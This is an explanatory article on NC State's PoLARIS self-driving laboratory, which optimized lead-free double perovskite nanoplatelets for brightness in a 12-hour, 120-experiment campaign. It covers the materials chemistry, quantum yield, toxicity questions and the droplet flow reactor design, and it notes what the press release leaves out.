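# PoLARIS: how NC State's self-driving laboratory optimized a lead-free nanomaterial in 12 hours, and how to judge the result

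## What NC State announced, and the ideas needed to follow it

PoLARIS is a self-driving laboratory at North Carolina State University (NC State), in which automated equipment makes and measures samples of a material while an algorithm chooses each next experiment. The name is short for "perovskite laboratory for autonomous reaction inference and synthesis". On May 4, 2026, researchers at NC State and Brown University reported in *Nature Communications* that PoLARIS had run 120 experiments in one 12-hour campaign, an uninterrupted series of experiments toward a set objective. The campaign produced a recipe for brighter lead-free light-emitting crystals.

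The crystals are double perovskite nanoplatelets, very thin flakes made of up to six chemical elements. PoLARIS grew them by a continuous-flow heat-up reaction, in which the starting chemicals mix first and then heat up together as they flow through a narrow reactor, instead of sitting in a flask.

Everything stated here about PoLARIS comes from NC State's press release, *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*, and from the article's abstract, which the release reprints. Neither gives the exact composition of the winning crystal or a figure for how efficiently it emits light. Both also omit the brightness at the start of the campaign, so the size of the improvement is unknown. NC State calls the result "best-in-class" without naming the materials in the comparison.

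Milad Abolhasani, the professor who led the work, says that PoLARIS also helped the team understand why the best recipe worked. The team used dynamic flow experiments, in which they measured continuously while conditions changed instead of waiting for them to settle. Neither the release nor the abstract gives the explanation. NC State also reports that the equipment can switch from searching for a material to manufacturing it continuously, but gives no production rate. The abstract presents PoLARIS as a path toward other multi-element nanocrystals, including "high-entropy" ones, in which several elements share the same kind of position in the crystal. It describes results only for double perovskite nanoplatelets.

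The "I" in PoLARIS comes from "inference", but the article's title, as the release prints it, is about exploring reaction "interference". Either word would make sense, because several reactions in one liquid can interfere with each other and the researchers want to infer how they do so. The release does not explain the difference, which could be deliberate or a slip. A separate project, the Polymer Laboratory for AI, Robotics, Informatics, and Standards, also uses the name. The University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory have a $20 million grant for it, according to the University of Chicago's *AI-powered robotic labs at UChicago, Argonne receive $20 million NSF grant*.

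### The team and its earlier laboratories

Seven of the article's nine authors are at NC State. Abolhasani, of the department of chemical and biomolecular engineering, is the corresponding author, and the Ph.D. student Junbin Li is the first author. The other NC State authors are the Ph.D. students Fernando Delgado-Licona, Jinge Xu, Nikolai Mukhin and Sina Sadeghi, and the undergraduate Hayden Perry. Ou Chen, a professor of chemistry, and the graduate student Zhenyang Liu are at Brown. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) supported the work under grants 2315996 and 2315997. NC State does not give the grant amounts.

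The NSF is also funding a broader plan that involves both universities. *$2M NSF Grant for Self-Driving Labs Will Accelerate Discovery*, by Nicole Zelniker of NC State's engineering college, describes a four-year award to NC State, Brown and the University at Buffalo to link self-driving laboratories across institutions. The University at Buffalo's *Accelerated Discovery of Perovskite Nanomaterials Using Distributed Self-Driving Labs* describes what appears to be Buffalo's share, which provides $480,000 from October 2025 to September 2029 and targets lead-free perovskite nanocrystals. The aim is close to that of PoLARIS, but the PoLARIS release does not list this award among its funding.

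Abolhasani and Chen had already worked together on Smart Dope, a self-driving laboratory that NC State announced earlier. It worked on quantum dots (semiconductor particles a few billionths of a meter across) made of perovskites containing lead. Rainbow, a laboratory with several robots that also searches for better quantum dots, followed in August 2025. According to NC State's *Meet Rainbow* (2025), it can run up to 1,000 experiments a day, or about one every 86 seconds. PoLARIS averaged one every six minutes. The comparison is rough because the two laboratories make different materials with different equipment, but it suggests that PoLARIS's speed is not what makes it new. The abstract emphasizes the chemical complexity of the material and the combination of searching for better results with studying how the crystals form.

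### The crystal and its brightness

Perovskites are a large family of crystals that share one arrangement of atoms, with the general formula ABX₃. In the ones relevant here, A is an ion with one positive charge, such as cesium. B is a metal ion with two positive charges, typically lead. X is a halide, a negatively charged ion of an element such as chlorine, bromine or iodine. Nanocrystals of cesium lead halide emit light brightly, and chemists can tune their properties, but lead is toxic, so researchers began searching for alternatives, as *Surface Stabilization of the Cubic Phase in Lithium Alloyed Double Perovskite Nanocrystals* describes.

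A double perovskite replaces the lead with two other metals while keeping the total charge the same. Two units of the ordinary formula, written together as A₂B₂X₆, contain two lead ions with four positive charges in total. One metal ion with a single positive charge and one with three also add up to four, so they can replace the two lead ions. The resulting formula is A₂M(I)M(III)X₆, where the Roman numerals give the charges of the two metals. In Cs₂AgInCl₆, for example, silver supplies one charge and indium three.

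That compound has four elements. A chemist can get to six by alloying, which means replacing part of one element with another while keeping the crystal structure. *Low-dose real-time X-ray imaging with nontoxic double perovskite scintillators* describes a crystal for X-ray imaging in which sodium replaced some of the silver and bismuth replaced some of the indium. X-ray measurements confirmed that the structure had stayed the same. The resulting crystal contained cesium, silver, sodium, indium, bismuth and chlorine. NC State does not name the elements in its nanoplatelets, and PoLARIS may have reached six elements another way.

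A nanoplatelet is a flat crystal a few billionths of a meter thick. It grows in a liquid from precursors, dissolved starting chemicals that each supply one or more of the crystal's elements. When several precursors share the liquid, a change meant to help one element enter the crystal can disrupt the supply of another. For example, a higher temperature may speed up a slow reaction but also promote an unwanted one. So a chemist cannot simply find the best amount of each ingredient separately and then combine the answers.

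The team wanted nanoplatelets with the brightest photoluminescence, the light a material gives off after absorbing light. An incoming photon, the smallest unit of light, lifts an electron in the crystal to a higher energy. When the electron drops back, the crystal may release the energy as a new photon or lose it, mostly as heat.

The usual measure of how well a material does this is its photoluminescence quantum yield (PLQY), the share of absorbed photons that it re-emits. A material that emits 40 photons for every 100 it absorbs has a PLQY of 40%. Brightness in the everyday sense also depends on how much light the sample absorbs, so a concentrated sample with a modest PLQY can outshine a dilute one with a high PLQY. The release discusses brightness but gives no PLQY, so a reader cannot tell from it what share of absorbed photons the best nanoplatelets re-emit.

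The release also uses "safer" often, but only to mean that crystals are free of lead or other heavy metals. NC State reports no toxicity test.

### The loop, and who decides what

A recipe for such a crystal is a list of settings, such as the amount of each precursor, the temperature and the reaction time. The number of possible recipes grows very fast with the number of settings. Nine settings with ten possible values each give a billion combinations. NC State says there are billions of potential recipes for PoLARIS, though it does not say how many settings it counted or how many values it allowed for each. PoLARIS made 120 samples, so even if there were only one billion recipes, it tried about one in eight million.

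Chemists have long searched large numbers of recipes by planning a set of experiments in advance and running them all, but the plan soon becomes too big. Testing five settings at only three values each requires 243 experiments, about twice as many as PoLARIS ran. A self-driving laboratory works in a closed loop instead. According to the paper on *ChemOS*, a program for running such laboratories, the algorithm builds a model from the results so far, uses it to recommend the next experiment, and refines it with the new measurement. If hot recipes with a long reaction time keep giving dull crystals, the algorithm can stop testing them, whereas a fixed plan would still include the rest of them.

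PoLARIS tests each recipe in a tiny droplet that flows through the equipment and serves as a reaction vessel. Instruments automatically analyze the droplet and send the results to the algorithm, which adjusts the recipe. NC State says this happens in "rounds" but does not say how many experiments make up a round. That number affects how much the algorithm could learn during the process, because it could have adjusted the recipe 119 times with one experiment per round but only 11 times with ten.

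How much of this work people still do varies from one laboratory to the next. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs in chemistry*, sort laboratories by the part that a human researcher plays:

| Degree of autonomy | What people do while the experiments run |
|---|---|
| Piecewise | Carry results to the algorithm and carry its chosen recipes back to the equipment |
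| Semi-closed-loop | Step in for part of each cycle, for example to take measurements or reset the equipment |
| Closed-loop | Nothing: the system makes, measures, resets and chooses without help |
| Self-motivated | Nothing, and the system also sets its own scientific objectives |

In early 2024 Volk and Abolhasani wrote that no platform had yet reached the self-motivated level. PoLARIS has not reached it either. Its abstract describes the selection of experiments as closed-loop, but people set the goal.

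Even with a closed loop, people still have to build the equipment and prepare and refill the precursors. Volk and Abolhasani describe one of their own droplet reactors, which could run for a month without stopping or cleaning, except that one precursor spoiled within two days and someone had to prepare a fresh batch each time. They would therefore credit that system with two days of unassisted operation, or a month with people's help. The PoLARIS campaign took 12 hours, but NC State does not say how long the preparation took or whether anyone had to step in during the run.

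Such interventions are fairly common elsewhere. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix and bake powders through the night, a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop the work. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the system then alerts a graduate student, who can log in from home, check the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. People there also set the direction of the research.

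For PoLARIS, the researchers selected the precursors and set the objective of making lead-free double perovskite nanoplatelets with the brightest photoluminescence. The algorithm then chose the recipes, varying factors such as precursor amounts, temperature and reaction time.

The algorithm used the 120 experiments to search within limits that chemists had already set, which affects how one should read the word "discovers" in the release's headline. By changing the precursor amounts, it could change the proportions of the elements in the liquid, and so perhaps in the crystal. It could not add an element that none of the precursors contained, or decide that another property, such as how long the crystals last in moist air, deserved more attention than brightness. If the chemists had chosen poor precursors, the algorithm could only have found the best of a set of poor materials.

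## Choosing the material and the objective

### Replacing lead

Lead halide perovskites set a high standard for any replacement because they emit pure colors and manufacturers can apply them from solution. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Dimensional Cs₂AgInₓBi₁₋ₓCl₆ Alloyed Double Perovskite Nanoplatelets for Solution-Processed Light-Emitting Diodes*, name toxicity and instability as the two main obstacles to wider use of the lead perovskites. The obstacles are connected because a crystal that breaks down in rain releases its lead. *Recent Developments in Lead and Lead-Free Halide Perovskite Nanostructures* cites research indicating that lead from leaking perovskites can pass through soil and plants into human food.

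The most direct remedy would be to replace lead with another metal that has two positive charges. Tin and germanium are the obvious candidates, but both easily lose two more electrons in air, which makes the crystals unstable, according to *Colloidal Quasi-2D Cs₂AgBiBr₆ Double Perovskite Nanosheets*. Germanium is also rare and expensive.

Double perovskites avoid the problem by replacing each pair of lead ions with one singly charged metal ion, usually sodium, silver or copper, and one triply charged ion, usually bismuth, indium or antimony. In Cs₂AgInCl₆, each silver or indium ion sits inside an octahedron of six chloride ions. Silver and indium octahedra alternate through the crystal, and cesium ions fill the spaces between them.

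Silver and sodium ions carry the same charge, as do indium and bismuth ions, so a chemist can alloy either pair in any proportion and the charges still balance. Alloying matters because most of the unalloyed compounds emit light poorly.

### Why the simplest versions glow weakly

Electrons in a semiconductor fill a range of energies called the valence band. A higher range, the conduction band, is normally empty. The band gap between them is a range of energies that no electron in a perfect crystal can have. When an absorbed photon lifts an electron across the gap, the electron leaves behind a vacancy called a hole, which acts like a positive charge. The electron and hole can attract each other and form a pair called an exciton.

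Emission then competes with the loss of energy as heat. If excitons emit light at a rate k_r and lose their energy in other ways at a rate k_nr, then

PLQY = k_r / (k_r + k_nr).

A chemist can raise the PLQY by speeding up emission or slowing the losses. In simple double perovskites, the main difficulty is usually slow emission, for reasons that vary by compound.

Cs₂AgBiCl₆ has an indirect band gap, meaning that an electron in the lowest state of the conduction band has a different momentum from one in the highest state of the valence band. A photon carries almost no momentum, so an electron cannot drop between these states by emitting a photon alone. It must also exchange momentum with a vibration of the crystal, which makes emission unlikely.

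Cs₂AgInCl₆ has a direct gap, in which the momenta match, but the crystal's symmetry weakens light emission. Reflecting every atom through a central point leaves the crystal unchanged. Under that reflection, an electron's wave function (the mathematical description of where it may be) either keeps its sign or reverses it, a property called parity. The strength of a transition depends on the integral ∫ψ_c* **r** ψ_v dV, where ψ_c and ψ_v are the wave functions in the conduction and valence bands and **r** is position. Because **r** reverses its sign under the reflection, contributions from opposite points cancel when the two wave functions have equal parity. The states on either side of the gap in Cs₂AgInCl₆ have equal parity, so the transition between them is "parity-forbidden", which weakens absorption as well as emission.

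Cs₂NaBiCl₆ is dim for another reason, according to Zhu, Zito and colleagues (2020) in *Compositional Tuning of Carrier Dynamics in Cs₂Na₁₋ₓAgₓBiCl₆ Double-Perovskite Nanocrystals*. They calculated that it has a direct gap and an allowed transition, but that the hole sits mainly on chlorine and the electron mainly on bismuth, so the two barely overlap. Their nanocrystals of this compound emitted no light. However, *Mapping Uncharted Lead-Free Halide Perovskites and Related Low-Dimensional Structures* lists Cs₂NaBiCl₆ as an indirect-gap compound, so the cause is not settled.

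Many double perovskites also form self-trapped excitons. The excited electron and hole distort the crystal around them, which lowers their energy and holds them in place. Part of the absorbed energy goes into the distortion, so the emitted photon has much less energy than the absorbed one, and the light spreads over a broad range of colors. One double perovskite powder emits from 400 to 800 nanometers, which covers the whole visible range, and *State of the Art and Prospects for Halide Perovskite Nanocrystals* attributes this emission to a distortion of the octahedra around silver.

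Self-trapping delays emission, which gives excitons more time to lose their energy without emitting light, but the crystal can still be bright. In the brightest silver-based double perovskites, self-trapped excitons produce most of the light. Chemists need to get excitons into that state before defects capture them.

### A narrow peak at 90% indium

Three years before PoLARIS, Ou Chen's group at Brown worked on this problem by hand with partners in China. They made the first alloyed double perovskite nanoplatelets with the formula Cs₂AgInₓBi₁₋ₓCl₆, in which indium occupies a fraction x of the triply charged positions and bismuth occupies the rest. The crystals were 150 to 250 nanometers wide and about 3.6 nanometers thick, or 5.1 nanometers including the organic molecules on their surfaces. Zhenyang Liu, the first author of that study, is also an author of the PoLARIS article.

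The team made six compositions, from pure bismuth to pure indium. The PLQY stayed below 1% in compositions with up to 50% indium, rose steeply to 40.1% at 90% indium, and fell to about 2% in crystals with no bismuth. Replacing a tenth of the indium with bismuth therefore raised the PLQY about twentyfold.

The peak comes from two opposing effects. As indium replaces bismuth, the band gap changes from indirect to direct, which removes the mismatch in momentum. But pure Cs₂AgInCl₆ has the symmetry that forbids the transition. A small amount of bismuth breaks that symmetry. At 90% indium, the crystal has a direct gap and still contains enough bismuth to allow the transition.

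Liu and colleagues checked this explanation with quantum-mechanical calculations for three model crystals: ordinary Cs₂AgInCl₆, a thin sheet of it, and a sheet in which bismuth replaced 25% of the indium. Holes could move more easily in the thin sheet, but the transition remained forbidden there and became likely only in the sheet with bismuth. The brightest sample contained 10% bismuth, so the calculations support the mechanism but don't predict how much bismuth gives the brightest material.

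The team's measurements suggest that bismuth also slows the losses. Excitons lasted 3.7 nanoseconds on average in the pure indium nanoplatelets and 403 nanoseconds in the brightest alloy. The total rate k_r + k_nr is one divided by the lifetime, and multiplying it by the PLQY gives a rough value for k_r. By this estimate, losses were about 180 times slower in the alloy, and emission was about five times slower. The comparison is crude, because the lifetimes are averages and the two materials emit from different excited states. Still, it suggests that much of the gain came from moving excitons into a self-trapped state in which they lasted long enough to emit.

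Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe bismuth's role in a similar way. In *Lead-free Cs₂Ag₁₋ₓNaₓIn₁₋yBiyCl₆ perovskite films with broad warm-yellow emission*, they studied films that also contained sodium, and concluded that sodium made the forbidden transition allowed and that bismuth reduced the losses.

It is less clear how much the flat shape contributed to the 40.1%. *State of the Art and Prospects for Halide Perovskite Nanocrystals* summarizes an earlier series of nanocrystals with the same elements, in which PLQY also peaked at 90% indium, reaching 36.6%. The difference of 3.5 percentage points is small for samples from different laboratories, so composition seems to explain most of the result.

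Six compositions are also too few to locate the peak exactly. The true maximum could be at 85% or 95% indium, and a chemist who worked in steps of 25% would have skipped the best sample. This is one practical argument for letting an algorithm choose the next composition from the results so far.

### Flat faces and fewer traps

Later in 2023, *Facet-Defect Tolerant Bi-Doped Cs₂AgₓNa₁₋ₓInCl₆ Nanoplatelets* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reported a much larger effect of shape in crystals that also contained sodium. "Bi-doped" means that a small amount of bismuth was added. The nanoplatelets had a PLQY close to 100%, then a record for lead-free metal halides at the nanoscale, while nanocubes with the same composition and surface molecules reached only 40%.

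Since the two kinds of crystal had the same ingredients, the team looked for the cause at their surfaces. Surface atoms lack some neighbors, and a missing or badly bonded atom can create a trap, an energy level inside the band gap that captures an electron or hole. A shallow trap lies close to the edge of a band, so the charge can escape and may still produce light. A deep trap lies further inside the gap and usually turns the energy into heat. According to the team's calculations, defects on the flat faces of these crystals create shallow traps, while defects along the edges create deep ones.

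A nanoplatelet has relatively little edge for its surface area. For example, a cube with 10-nanometer sides has 120 nanometers of edge and 600 square nanometers of surface. A square platelet 200 nanometers wide, with the thickness that Liu and colleagues measured, has about a tenth as much edge per unit of surface. If edge defects cause most of the losses, making the crystals flat should reduce k_nr considerably.

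Zhang and colleagues used six elements, cesium, silver, sodium, indium, bismuth and chlorine, which is the maximum NC State gives for the PoLARIS nanoplatelets. Chen's group had already used the five other than sodium, and adding sodium would have been a natural next step. Based on this earlier work, the same six elements are a plausible guess at the PoLARIS ingredients, but the sixth could also have been potassium, lithium or a second halide.

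Even if the guess is right, the list of elements is a poor guide to brightness. *Surface-Passivated Pb-Free Double Perovskite Halide Quantum Dots* (Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a PLQY of only 19% with the same six elements. *Lead-Free Halide Perovskites for Light Emission* describes nanocrystals from a room-temperature method that reached 64%. In *Alloying Bi-Doped Cs₂Ag₁₋ₓNaₓInCl₆ Nanocrystals with K⁺ Cations Modulates Surface Ligands Density* (2022), Liu, Zito and colleagues, a separate team in Italy, raised the PLQY of their crystals from about 30% to about 60% by changing how they made them.

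| Material made from Cs, Ag, Na, In, Bi and Cl | PLQY | Where described |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots with 40% sodium and 10% bismuth | 19% | Shen and colleagues |
| Nanocrystals with 60% sodium | 22% | Zhu and colleagues |
| Nanocubes | 40% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Nanocrystals made without stray metallic silver | about 60% | Liu, Zito and colleagues |
| Nanocrystals with 83% sodium and 12% bismuth | 64% | *Lead-Free Halide Perovskites for Light Emission* |
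| Powder with 40% sodium and a trace of bismuth | 86% | *State of the Art and Prospects for Halide Perovskite Nanocrystals* |
| Nanoplatelets | close to 100% | Zhang and colleagues |

The table lists sodium as a percentage of the singly charged positions and bismuth as a percentage of the triply charged positions.

More recent records come from materials containing other elements. *Near-Unity Quantum Yield Conductive Inks of Lead-Free Double Perovskite Quantum Dots* (2025) describes Cs₂NaInCl₆ crystals with added antimony and manganese. Their PLQY was close to 100%, partly because the additions helped keep the metals in their alternating positions. Perovskite-Info's *Researchers design record-efficiency lead-free double perovskite nanocrystals for high-definition green emission* reports 99% for Cs₂NaTbCl₆ with antimony and cerium, which absorb the incoming photons and pass the energy to terbium,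 which emits the light.

In August 2025, Shaili, Kim and Burda (*Retraction*, 2025) withdrew a paper that had claimed what appeared to be a record PLQY of 100% for Cs₂NaInCl₆ with added lanthanides. Burda had found that several of its spectra were duplicates.

Photoluminescence quantum yields (PLQYs) near 100% remain rare. The 2025 review *Lead-free halide double-perovskite nanocrystals* lists low PLQY among the field's open problems, along with surface defects and forbidden transitions.

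### Keeping the precursors in balance

The values in the table vary partly because it is difficult to get several elements into one crystal at the right time. Each precursor releases its element at its own speed. An element that arrives early may form an unwanted solid or make up too much of the first part of the crystal. Liu and colleagues say this difficulty had limited control over the shape of nanocrystals with several components, especially when growth begins at a low temperature.

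Their measurements show how the product can differ from the recipe. For one sample, they supplied cesium, silver, indium, bismuth and chlorine in the ratio 2.0 : 1.0 : 0.3 : 0.7 : 6.0 and measured 2.0 : 1.2 : 0.3 : 0.6 : 5.2 in the finished nanoplatelets. They considered this a good match, and some of the difference may be measurement error, but they measured 20% more silver and 14% less bismuth than they had supplied. Differences of that size could matter near a peak as narrow as the one at 90% indium.

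Silver is a particular problem because its ions easily pick up electrons and turn into metal. The Italian team found that tiny particles of metallic silver formed briefly during the reaction, and that preventing them produced the rise in PLQY from 30% to 60%. According to their calculations, a single neutral silver atom on a nanocrystal's surface is enough to create deep traps. Replacing up to 7% of the sodium with potassium raised the PLQY further, to about 70%. The potassium expanded the crystal slightly, so the organic molecules on the surface could pack together better and cover more of the defects.

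The same ingredient can also help in one way and harm in another. Zhu and colleagues replaced the sodium in Cs₂NaBiCl₆ with silver, in steps from 0% to 100%. The PLQY peaked at about 3%, when silver had replaced only 5% of the sodium. In their calculations, sodium acted as a barrier that kept each exciton close to a silver ion, where it could emit light. But sodium also deepened the traps at bismuth ions on the surface. Whether more sodium helps therefore depends on how well the surface molecules, a separate part of the recipe, cover those bismuth ions.

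Interactions like these make the search large even with a fixed list of elements. A chemist can choose x and y independently in crystals of the formula Cs₂Ag₁₋yNayInₓBi₁₋ₓCl₆. Varying each in steps of 10% gives 11 values for each and 121 compositions in total, compared with 120 experiments in the PoLARIS campaign. That count assumes only one temperature and one reaction time per composition.

### What a brightness objective leaves out

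An algorithm that searches such a space needs a way to score each result. PoLARIS optimized for brightness, a reasonable choice because instruments can measure emitted light within seconds. But reducing a sample to one score discards information. In *Beyond Scalar Objectives*, Bulanadi, Baxter and colleagues (2026) point out that scientists often consider performance, stability and cost together and find it hard to give each an exact weight. They also warn that a noisy measurement can produce a meaningless score, which the algorithm then treats as valid.

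Their alternative, developed for automated microscopes, is to show an expert two results at a time and ask which is more promising. A model learns the expert's preferences from the answers. In one test with a known correct ranking, the correlation between the model's ranking and the correct one reached about 0.8 when the expert could call a pair equal, but stayed near 0.1 when the expert had to pick a winner every time. Using such a method in PoLARIS would have required a person to answer questions throughout the 12 hours.

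A brightness score may not account for color. Liu and colleagues' best nanoplatelets emitted yellowish-green light centered at 555 nanometers, whereas those without bismuth emitted blue light at 436 nanometers. An algorithm that optimized only PLQY would select the yellow-green ones even if the user needed blue. It would also leave out the width of the emission band. Broad emission suits white lamps, but displays need narrow bands, and *All-Inorganic Lead-Free Perovskite Variant Nanocrystals for Advanced Photonic Applications* lists broad emission among the problems of lead-free materials for deep-blue display light. The terbium crystals are an exception, with a green band only about 10 nanometers wide.

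PLQY also compares the numbers of photons absorbed and emitted, not their energies. The brightest alloy absorbed strongly at 368 nanometers and emitted at 555. Since a photon's energy is inversely proportional to its wavelength, each emitted photon carried about two thirds of the energy of one absorbed at 368 nanometers. Even with a PLQY of 100%, about a third of the absorbed energy would have become heat.

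Stability is harder to include in the objective because testing it takes time. Liu and colleagues left a film of their best nanoplatelets in ordinary air for 25 days and saw little change in its emission. In other tests, putting films in liquid for about a minute raised the PLQY by 23% in water and lowered it by 9% in acetone and 11% in ethanol. The brightest composition was also fairly durable, but the team learned that only after the campaign. A 12-hour campaign could include the one-minute tests but not the 25-day test.

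High brightness and low cost are conflicting goals. Brightness peaks at 90% indium, but that composition requires both silver and indium, and *Stability of Cs₂NaBiBr₆ and Cs₂NaBiCl₆* describes their high prices as an obstacle to large-scale production. Cs₂NaBiCl₆ contains neither metal, but it gave off no light in the work of Zhu and colleagues. An algorithm set to maximize brightness will not use less indium to reduce cost unless the researchers limit the amount of indium or include its price in the score.

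The objective also suits some of the intended uses better than others. NC State mentions photodetectors and producing fuel from solar energy. Both require extracting the excited charges before they recombine, whereas photoluminescence depends on recombination. A high PLQY is still useful because it indicates few deep traps. But self-trapping holds charges in place, which helps a lamp and can hinder a detector. A search for high PLQY would reject Cs₂AgBiBr₆, which emits little or no light, even though chemists have used thin crystals of it in photodetectors and to convert carbon dioxide with light.

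### Whether "heavy metal-free" fits

The researchers also wanted the crystals to be "lead- or heavy metal-free", but "heavy metal" has no single agreed definition. One common rule counts metals denser than 5 grams per cubic centimeter. Lead has a density of 11.3, silver 10.5, bismuth 9.8, indium 7.3 and antimony 6.7. Bismuth, indium and antimony are the usual choices for the triply charged metal, so by this rule hardly any common double perovskite is free of heavy metals. Bismuth also counts as heavy by atomic number, since it comes directly after lead in the periodic table. *Low-dose real-time X-ray imaging with nontoxic double perovskite scintillators* describes adding bismuth to the crystals because heavy atoms absorb X-rays well, and calls it a "green" element in the same passage.

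Some people use "heavy metal" to mean a toxic metal. In that sense the phrase might still fit, because bismuth is reputed to be harmless and doctors use some of its compounds as medicines. In *The Toxicity of Lead and Lead-Free Perovskite Precursors and Nanocrystals* (2025), Maietta, Otero-Martínez and colleagues tested bismuth's reputation by exposing human lung and liver cells to nanocrystals of two lead perovskites and of Cs₂AgBiBr₆, and to several precursors. In the lung cells, all three kinds of nanocrystal were toxic at 100 micromoles per liter and above. Among the precursors, bismuth acetate was at least as harmful as the lead salts, and cesium carbonate caused no harm.

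The team also exposed zebrafish embryos to the precursors for up to 96 hours and estimated the concentration that would kill 10% of them, which is lower for more toxic substances. The estimates were 4.8 micromoles per liter for bismuth acetate, 5.8 for lead iodide and 84.5 for tin bromide. Bismuth was about as toxic as lead in this test, and tin was far less toxic. An earlier study had found tin iodide more toxic than lead iodide. Maietta and colleagues attribute the discrepancy partly to differences in the solvent and in how much metal reached the animals.

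These results do not transfer directly to the nanoplatelets. The fish test used dissolved salts because the nanocrystals were not soluble enough, and soluble bismuth compounds tend to be more toxic than insoluble ones. Silver reached the cells only as part of the Cs₂AgBiBr₆ crystal, and the team did not test a silver salt separately. A 96-hour test also cannot show the main harm from lead, which builds up in bones over years and damages the nervous system and other organs. In an alloy with 90% indium, bismuth fills only a tenth of the positions for triply charged ions, and indium, which the experiments did not test, fills the rest.

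## Making and measuring crystals in flowing droplets

The PoLARIS reactor is microfluidic, meaning liquids flow through very narrow channels or tubes, and modular, meaning it consists of separate units. NC State does not give the droplet size, temperature range or reaction time, and does not name the instruments.

The same group has described a similar laboratory in much more detail. In *A self-driving fluidic lab for data-driven synthesis of lead-free perovskite nanocrystals*, Sadeghi, Mattsson and colleagues (2025) made cesium copper iodide (Cs₃Cu₂I₅), another lead-free crystal that emits light. They also used droplets and heat-up synthesis. Four of them, including Junbin Li and Abolhasani, also co-wrote the PoLARIS article. Their brick-shaped crystals contained three elements and were simpler than the PoLARIS nanoplatelets, which are thin sheets of up to six elements. PoLARIS may differ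 in any of the details below.

### From syringe to spectrum

A chemist first dissolves copper iodide, zinc iodide and cesium carbonate by hand, in separate flasks of an oily solvent. The zinc iodide improves the crystals without becoming part of them. All three flasks also contain oleic acid, and the copper and zinc flasks contain octylamine. These organic molecules help dissolve the metals and later cover the surfaces of the crystals. The chemist heats each flask under vacuum at 120 °C for an hour, then under nitrogen for another half hour, at 150 °C for the cesium and 120 °C for the others. After the solutions cool, the chemist loads them into gas-tight steel syringes.

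From there the equipment runs by itself. A computer sets the rates at which five pumps empty the syringes. Three pumps deliver the precursors, one delivers pure solvent for dilution, and one delivers a perfluorinated oil, which does not mix with the other liquids. A recipe consists of four flow rates and a temperature. The computer puts more cesium into the mixture by speeding up the cesium pump.

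The precursors and solvent meet at a junction, pass through a mixer with no moving parts, and reach a second, T-shaped junction, where the oil breaks the stream into droplets. The oil flows at half the rate of the precursor mixture, so it makes up a third of the total volume.

The droplets then enter a plastic tube, 0.76 millimeters in inner diameter, that runs through an aluminum plate. Electric heaters keep the plate at the chosen temperature, between 120 and 180 °C. The crystals form during the 40 to 60 seconds the droplets spend in the heat. The total flow rate was between 600 and 900 microliters per minute, which implies that the droplets moved at 2 to 3 centimeters per second through about 1.3 meters of heated tube.

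After cooling to room temperature, the droplets pass through two flow cells, short sections of tube where instruments shine light through the liquid. *Autonomous nanomanufacturing of lead-free metal halide perovskite nanocrystals* (Sadeghi, Bateni and colleagues, 2024) describes this arrangement for an earlier version of the laboratory. In one cell, an ultraviolet lamp excites the crystals, and a spectrometer records the light they emit from a right angle to the lamp, so that little of the lamp's light reaches it. In the other, light of many wavelengths passes through the tube to a second spectrometer, which measures how much light is lost at each wavelength.

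Droplets alternate with oil, so many readings measure the oil instead. According to the supplement to the 2024 paper, *Autonomous Nanomanufacturing of Lead-Free Metal Halide Perovskite Nanocrystals* (Sadeghi, Bateni and colleagues, 2023), the software records 500 spectra for each recipe and averages the 50 with the strongest signal, which should come from the centers of droplets. The strongest tenth of noisy readings is a little higher than the typical reading from a droplet, so this method slightly favors recipes with unsteady readings.

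In both of these laboratories, one recipe filled many droplets. The 2025 version used 2 milliliters of precursors per recipe, which would last three to five minutes at its flow rates. A flask experiment typically uses 10 to 100 milliliters. NC State describes PoLARIS as using one droplet per recipe, which suggests it needs even less than 2 milliliters. *Programmable Light-Driven Color Tuning of Perovskite Quantum Dots* describes a self-driving system with a similar "discovery mode" that uses single droplets in a tube holding 180 microliters. Using a single droplet saves material, but if something goes wrong in it, there are no other droplets with the same recipe to average out the error.

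The amount used per recipe also determines how long a campaign can run unattended. The 2025 laboratory could test about 90 recipes before someone had to refill the syringes. With the same syringes and consumption, PoLARIS's 120 experiments would have required a refill.

### Making the chemistry suit the pumps

Chemists developed most recipes for these crystals in flasks, and some do not work in a pump. In most published methods for cesium copper halides, the cesium solution partly solidifies when it cools to room temperature. A chemist using a flask can warm it again, but in a syringe the solid would settle out, leaving too little cesium in the liquid, and could block the tube. In the 2024 version, Sadeghi and colleagues kept the cesium dissolved by using at least five molecules of oleic acid for every cesium ion.

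The extra acid also ends up in the reaction, where it can affect the crystals. In 2025 the team therefore compared three sets of precursors. In the first, they changed only the cesium solution. In the second, they also adjusted the acid and octylamine in the copper and zinc solutions. The third was chemically similar to the second but, after dilution, about 3.7 times as concentrated. The third set produced the best crystals, but they were slightly less efficient than crystals that other groups had made in flasks with similar additives. Sadeghi and colleagues think this is probably because the precursors dissolve differently and take different forms in solution.

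This problem was probably harder for PoLARIS, because sources of up to six elements had to stay dissolved and then remain stable together after mixing. If one of the elements was silver, the chemists also had to keep it from turning into metal. Solubility limits the search before the algorithm starts, because a precursor that settles out in a syringe can't be used, even if it gives good crystals in a flask.

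The 2024 and 2025 versions also started the reaction differently. The earlier one used hot injection, in which a chemist adds one precursor to a hot solution of the others. In the flow system, the hot copper solution and hot oil met the room-temperature cesium solution, and crystals began to form on contact. A sudden start can be useful because many crystals begin growing at once and reach similar sizes. But halide perovskites form so quickly that the reaction can begin before the solutions have fully mixed. Some parts of the liquid then contain too much cesium and others too little, so the result depends on how well the streams mixed.

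Heat-up synthesis avoids this because each droplet contains the complete recipe before growth begins. The method works only if the mixture does not react at room temperature, and it does not prevent precursors from releasing their elements at different speeds as the droplet warms. Droplets in a narrow tube warm much faster than the mixture in a large flask, because heat has to travel less than 0.4 millimeters from the tube's inner wall to the center of the droplet.

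In an ordinary stream, liquid near the wall of a tube moves more slowly than liquid in the middle, so some of it spends longer in the heat, and the end of one recipe blends with the beginning of the next. Crystals can also stick to the wall. In droplet flow, a thin film of oil separates the reacting liquid from the wall, everything in a droplet travels together, and the motion stirs the contents. Sadeghi and colleagues report in their supplement that the oil also made it unnecessary to wash the tube between recipes.

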